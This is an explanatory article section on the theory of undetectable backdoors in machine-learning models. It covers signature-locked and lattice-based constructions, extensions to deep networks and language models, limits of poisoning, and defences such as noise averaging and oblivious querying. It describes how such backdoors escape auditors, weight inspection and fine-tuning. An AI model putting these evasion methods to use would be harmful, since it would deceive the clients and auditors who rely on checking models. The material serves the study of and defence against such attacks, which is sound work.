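where $\tilde h$ comes from the attacker's procedure and $h$ from the honest one. The security parameter $n$ grows with the size of the problem. The bound $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ eventually falls below $1/n$, $1/n^2$ and every other such power, and a test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of $n$.

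The left side is the gap between a scanner's detection rate and its false-alarm rate. The hypothetical scanner from earlier caught 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2% of clean ones, so its gap is 0.88. Against an undetectable backdoor, a scanner that flags 90% of backdoored models must also flag about 90% of clean ones.

Black-box undetectability covers tests that only send queries to the model. White-box undetectability also covers tests that read every weight and the training data. Neither covers tests that use evidence from outside the model, such as a trusted earlier copy of the weights or a log of user inputs.

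### A backdoor locked with a digital signature

A digital signature proves that a particular person approved a message. The signer uses a secret signing key to compute the signature, a string of bits that depends on the message, and publishes a verification key that anyone can use to check it. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the signing key, even after seeing valid signatures on many other messages.

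In Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box construction, the model treats part of its input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it answers as the original classifier would.

An auditor who queries the network will see a difference only by submitting a valid signature. If one 256-bit string is valid for a given message, a random guess has about a 1 in $10^{77}$ chance of matching it. Directed search doesn't help, because it relies on partly correct guesses changing the output slightly, and an almost correct signature has no more effect than a random one. Any efficient method of finding the trigger could also forge signatures.

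The theorem applies to every training procedure, as long as the input has room for a signature. Like most of modern cryptography, it relies on the assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It needs no other assumption. The backdoor is also "non-replicable", meaning that someone who has collected many triggered inputs still can't make a new one, whereas an ordinary patch trigger can be copied from a single photograph.

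An auditor who has the weights still can't find a working trigger, because the verification key doesn't help anyone forge a signature. But the auditor may well notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide from someone reading the network. A component with no role in judging loans would be a good reason to reject the model, even if nobody found the trigger.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can rebuild any network so that gradient descent leaves all its weights unchanged. Fine-tuning then can't remove the backdoor, but the model's owner would probably notice that fine-tuning has no effect at all.

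### Tampering only with the randomness

The white-box theorem concerns random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through a layer of random weights and trains only the layer after it:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

The numbers in $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random and stay fixed, while training chooses the weights $w_i$.

The attacker uses the client's data and follows the training algorithm exactly, but draws the $g_i$ dishonestly. They look like Gaussian noise but have a hidden regularity along one secret direction. Because of this regularity, adding the attacker's key to an input reverses the sign of almost every cosine, and so reverses the classification. The proof assumes that inputs don't lie extremely close to the decision boundary.

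To detect the backdoor, an auditor would have to distinguish these weights from random weights chosen without a backdoor. The theorem rules out any efficient test for this, even one that uses all the weights and training data, if certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the problems involve finding its shortest vectors. Cryptographers already rely on their difficulty for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A similar theorem for random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of neuron, relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which here means finding a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

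A proof-of-learning log wouldn't expose the attack, because every training step follows from the logged data and the previous weights. The client would also have to supply the random numbers or generate them jointly with the trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest both remedies, but note that they suit a trainer who provides only computing power. A trainer who also provides the expertise is much harder to check.

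Lazy-regime analysis also applies to a model with fixed random features, since the model is linear in the weights that training changes. A theorist can therefore calculate how much poisoned data an attack needs, even if inspecting the model can't reveal a backdoor. The calculation takes the features as given, so it can't show whether someone chose them dishonestly. This attack uses no poisoned examples, so a poisoning-budget curve doesn't measure how difficult it is.

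Training most real networks also updates their early layers, which would change the attacker's carefully sampled weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the white-box backdoors would survive such training, and they call the construction a proof of concept.

The key may also give its owner less power than the theorem suggests. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that an outsider without the key can efficiently construct stronger adversarial examples against the lattice-based model than the key provides. A robustness test could therefore show that the model is easy to fool, but it would have to give much the same result on honest models of this type, or it would detect the backdoor. The client would learn that the method is fragile, but not whether the trainer planted a backdoor.

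Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built small versions with ordinary numerical software. The backdoor worked, and six standard statistical checks found no significant difference from clean models. They argue that the checks were sensitive enough because comparing two clean models also gave no significant differences. But that comparison measures false alarms, and measuring sensitivity requires models with a difference that the checks ought to find.

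Their models had at most 128 inputs, and they warn that nobody has shown the lattice problem to be hard at these sizes. The theorem guarantees difficulty only as the problem grows. They also note that a company that keeps input logs might notice the attack, because the attacker adds the same key to every input. They did not test this, or detectors that choose each query based on earlier answers.

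### Extensions to deeper networks and language models

The 2022 white-box proofs apply to networks with a single hidden layer whose weights, before any backdoor is added, follow a known random distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that pretrained networks don't meet this condition, and extends the sparse-PCA approach to pretrained image classifiers with many layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends cryptographic backdoors to convolutional and transformer image classifiers. If an attacker alters a pretrained model, an auditor with a trusted copy of the original can still compare the two.

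Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability, in which even a test with unlimited computing power does little better than guessing whether a network has a backdoor. Their attacker generates the first layer of a deep network, which must be random, stay frozen during training and output fewer numbers than it receives. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers, such as pixel values. The backdoor key is a change that the attacker can make to any input with almost no effect on the output. The attacker could use it, for instance, to hide an alteration from a system that compares images.

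The backdoor is so hard to detect because honest random layers allow such changes too, though nobody can feasibly find them there. The main difference in the attacker's model is that the attacker knows how to find them, having generated the layer and the key together.

For a first layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs, a detector's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers, which gives a bound of 0.57. A detector within that bound could still be quite good, so the theorem gives the attacker little protection in this case. The demonstration also produced numerical descriptions of images instead of class labels, because an ordinary classifier with ten outputs would probably break the rule about later layers.

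*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers models that the developer has obfuscated, or rewritten so that they behave the same but nobody can work out how. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes the obfuscated versions of two programs of the same size and behaviour impossible to tell apart efficiently. Cryptographers believe this is possible, but the known methods are far too slow for practical use. An honest developer must also obfuscate the model, as Bogdanov and colleagues point out, so a buyer can avoid the problem by refusing obfuscated models.

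*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* also cites earlier work on transformer language models with backdoors that no efficient search can activate, even with access to the weights. As with signatures, someone who can't find the trigger may still be able to tell that a backdoor exists.

| Construction | Models covered | What the auditor may examine | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | any classifier with room for a signature in its input | queries and answers | one-way functions exist |
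| Random Fourier features | one fixed random layer, then a trained linear layer | weights and training data | lattice problems are hard |
| Obfuscation | models that honest developers would also obfuscate | the obfuscated model | secure obfuscation exists |
| Frozen first layer | deep networks that meet the constraints above | all weights | none for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems to keep outsiders from finding one |

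### Spare capacity and poisoned data

Other theorems show when a defender can succeed. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) studies attackers who can only add mislabelled, triggered examples to the training data. It defines "memorization capacity" as the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that a type of classifier can label in any way without changing its answers on ordinary data. Some attack of this kind can succeed if and only if the capacity is above zero.

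A classifier that labels temperatures as hot or cold using a single threshold, with training data from the whole range, has no room for a backdoor, because moving the threshold changes its answers for ordinary temperatures. A linear image classifier has room if the corner pixel is dark in all ordinary images, because the weight on that pixel can then take any value without affecting those images. Manoj and Blum prove that when a linear classifier has enough unused dimensions, even a random direction works as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know the data.

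In their linear example, the number of poisoned examples that guarantees success doesn't depend on the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues later found something similar for language models. But that number grows with the VC dimension, which is enormous for language models, so the theorem doesn't explain why 250 documents were enough.

An auditor can sometimes detect poisoned data during training. Suppose the auditor knows that a linear classifier can separate the clean data with a certain margin, meaning that every example lies at least that far from the boundary. If the trigger moves inputs by no more than this margin and there are enough poisoned examples, no linear classifier can fit all the training data with the full margin, so a failure to fit is evidence of poisoning.

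Manoj and Blum extend the idea to adversarial training, which requires the model to be right on every altered version of an example that the attacker might produce. Under their assumptions, this either detects the poison or gives a classifier that resists the backdoor. The learner must know which alterations are possible, and the clean data must contain no errors. Large networks are a difficult case because they usually have plenty of spare capacity and real datasets contain wrong labels. With wrong labels present, some remaining error wouldn't prove that the data was poisoned.

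### Which functions can a defender protect?

An auditor who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise a triggered input when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* studies this kind of detection with the game described earlier. The attacker must build a backdoor for a randomly drawn trigger while changing the function's answers on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs. The defender receives a function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

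With unlimited computation, the defender's lowest possible failure rate is proportional to $d\varepsilon$, up to the 50% of a random guess, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of functions. The defender collects the function's answers on ordinary inputs, uses them to predict its answer on the suspicious input, and repeats this with new samples. If most predictions disagree with the actual answer, the defender flags the input. A rarer trigger makes this easier, because the samples are less likely to include altered answers.

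If a class has a VC dimension of 10 billion and a backdoor affects one input in $10^{15}$, then $d\varepsilon$ is $10^{-5}$, so the theorem permits a very reliable defence. But the prediction method guarantees a low error rate only with far more than 10 billion samples, and the theorem sets no limit on the defence's computing time.

The paper proves that if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, an efficient backdoor defence exists for that class too. The reverse isn't always true, since decision trees are a natural class that is easier to defend than to learn. If all inputs are equally likely, a branch with $k$ yes-or-no questions receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of them. A backdoor that affects only a few inputs therefore needs an unusually long branch, and a defender can check for one by measuring the length of the branch that a suspicious input follows.

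Polynomial-size circuits are at the other extreme, and they include practically any efficient program. The paper proves that no efficient defence works for this whole class if secure obfuscation and related cryptographic tools exist. Neural networks can represent such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence can protect every possible network. Networks produced by ordinary training may be much easier to defend, but nobody has proved this.

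### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. The methods only need to query the model. They assume that the true labels have a known mathematical structure, but they don't limit how the attacker tampers with the model.

A simple case shows the principle. Suppose inputs are strings of bits, and the true label $f(x)$ is 1 if a fixed subset of the bits contains an odd number of 1s. For any random string $r$,

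$$f(x)=f(x\oplus r)\oplus f(r),$$

where $\oplus$ gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones. Instead of asking the model about $x$, the defender asks about $x\oplus r$ and $r$. Each of these strings is completely random on its own, so a trigger in $x$ never reaches the model. If the model is wrong on 1% of random strings, a pair of answers gives the wrong result at most 2% of the time. A majority vote over 15 pairs is wrong less than once in a billion.

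The 2024 results apply when the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function, or follow a function whose structure is concentrated in a few strong periodic patterns. The labels of photographs follow no comparable rule. Combining a picture of a stop sign with random pixels gives noise, and the label of that noise doesn't help determine the label of the sign.

The 2022 paper gives a defense for cases where similar inputs should have similar answers. The defender adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages the model's outputs. If the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does, it has almost no effect on the average. More noise protects against larger triggers but lowers accuracy, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a trigger that exceeds it.

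### Why practical scans still find backdoors

The impossibility theorems show that no efficient test can detect some backdoors, but the backdoors attackers actually use may still be detectable. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, for example, works because ordinary fine-tuning leaves traces. An attacker who poisons web pages doesn't control the random numbers used in training and can't add a signature check. Even for an attacker who controls the whole process, none of these results proves white-box undetectability for a language model trained in the usual way and released without obfuscation.

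Successful scans don't refute the theorems either. A scanner that catches every BadNets patch provides no evidence about a backdoor built from a lattice problem, just as investigators who read encrypted messages by exploiting weak passwords or faulty software haven't shown that the cipher is weak. To overturn the random-features theorem, researchers would have to find an error in the proof or an efficient test that keeps working as the models grow. Such a test would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.
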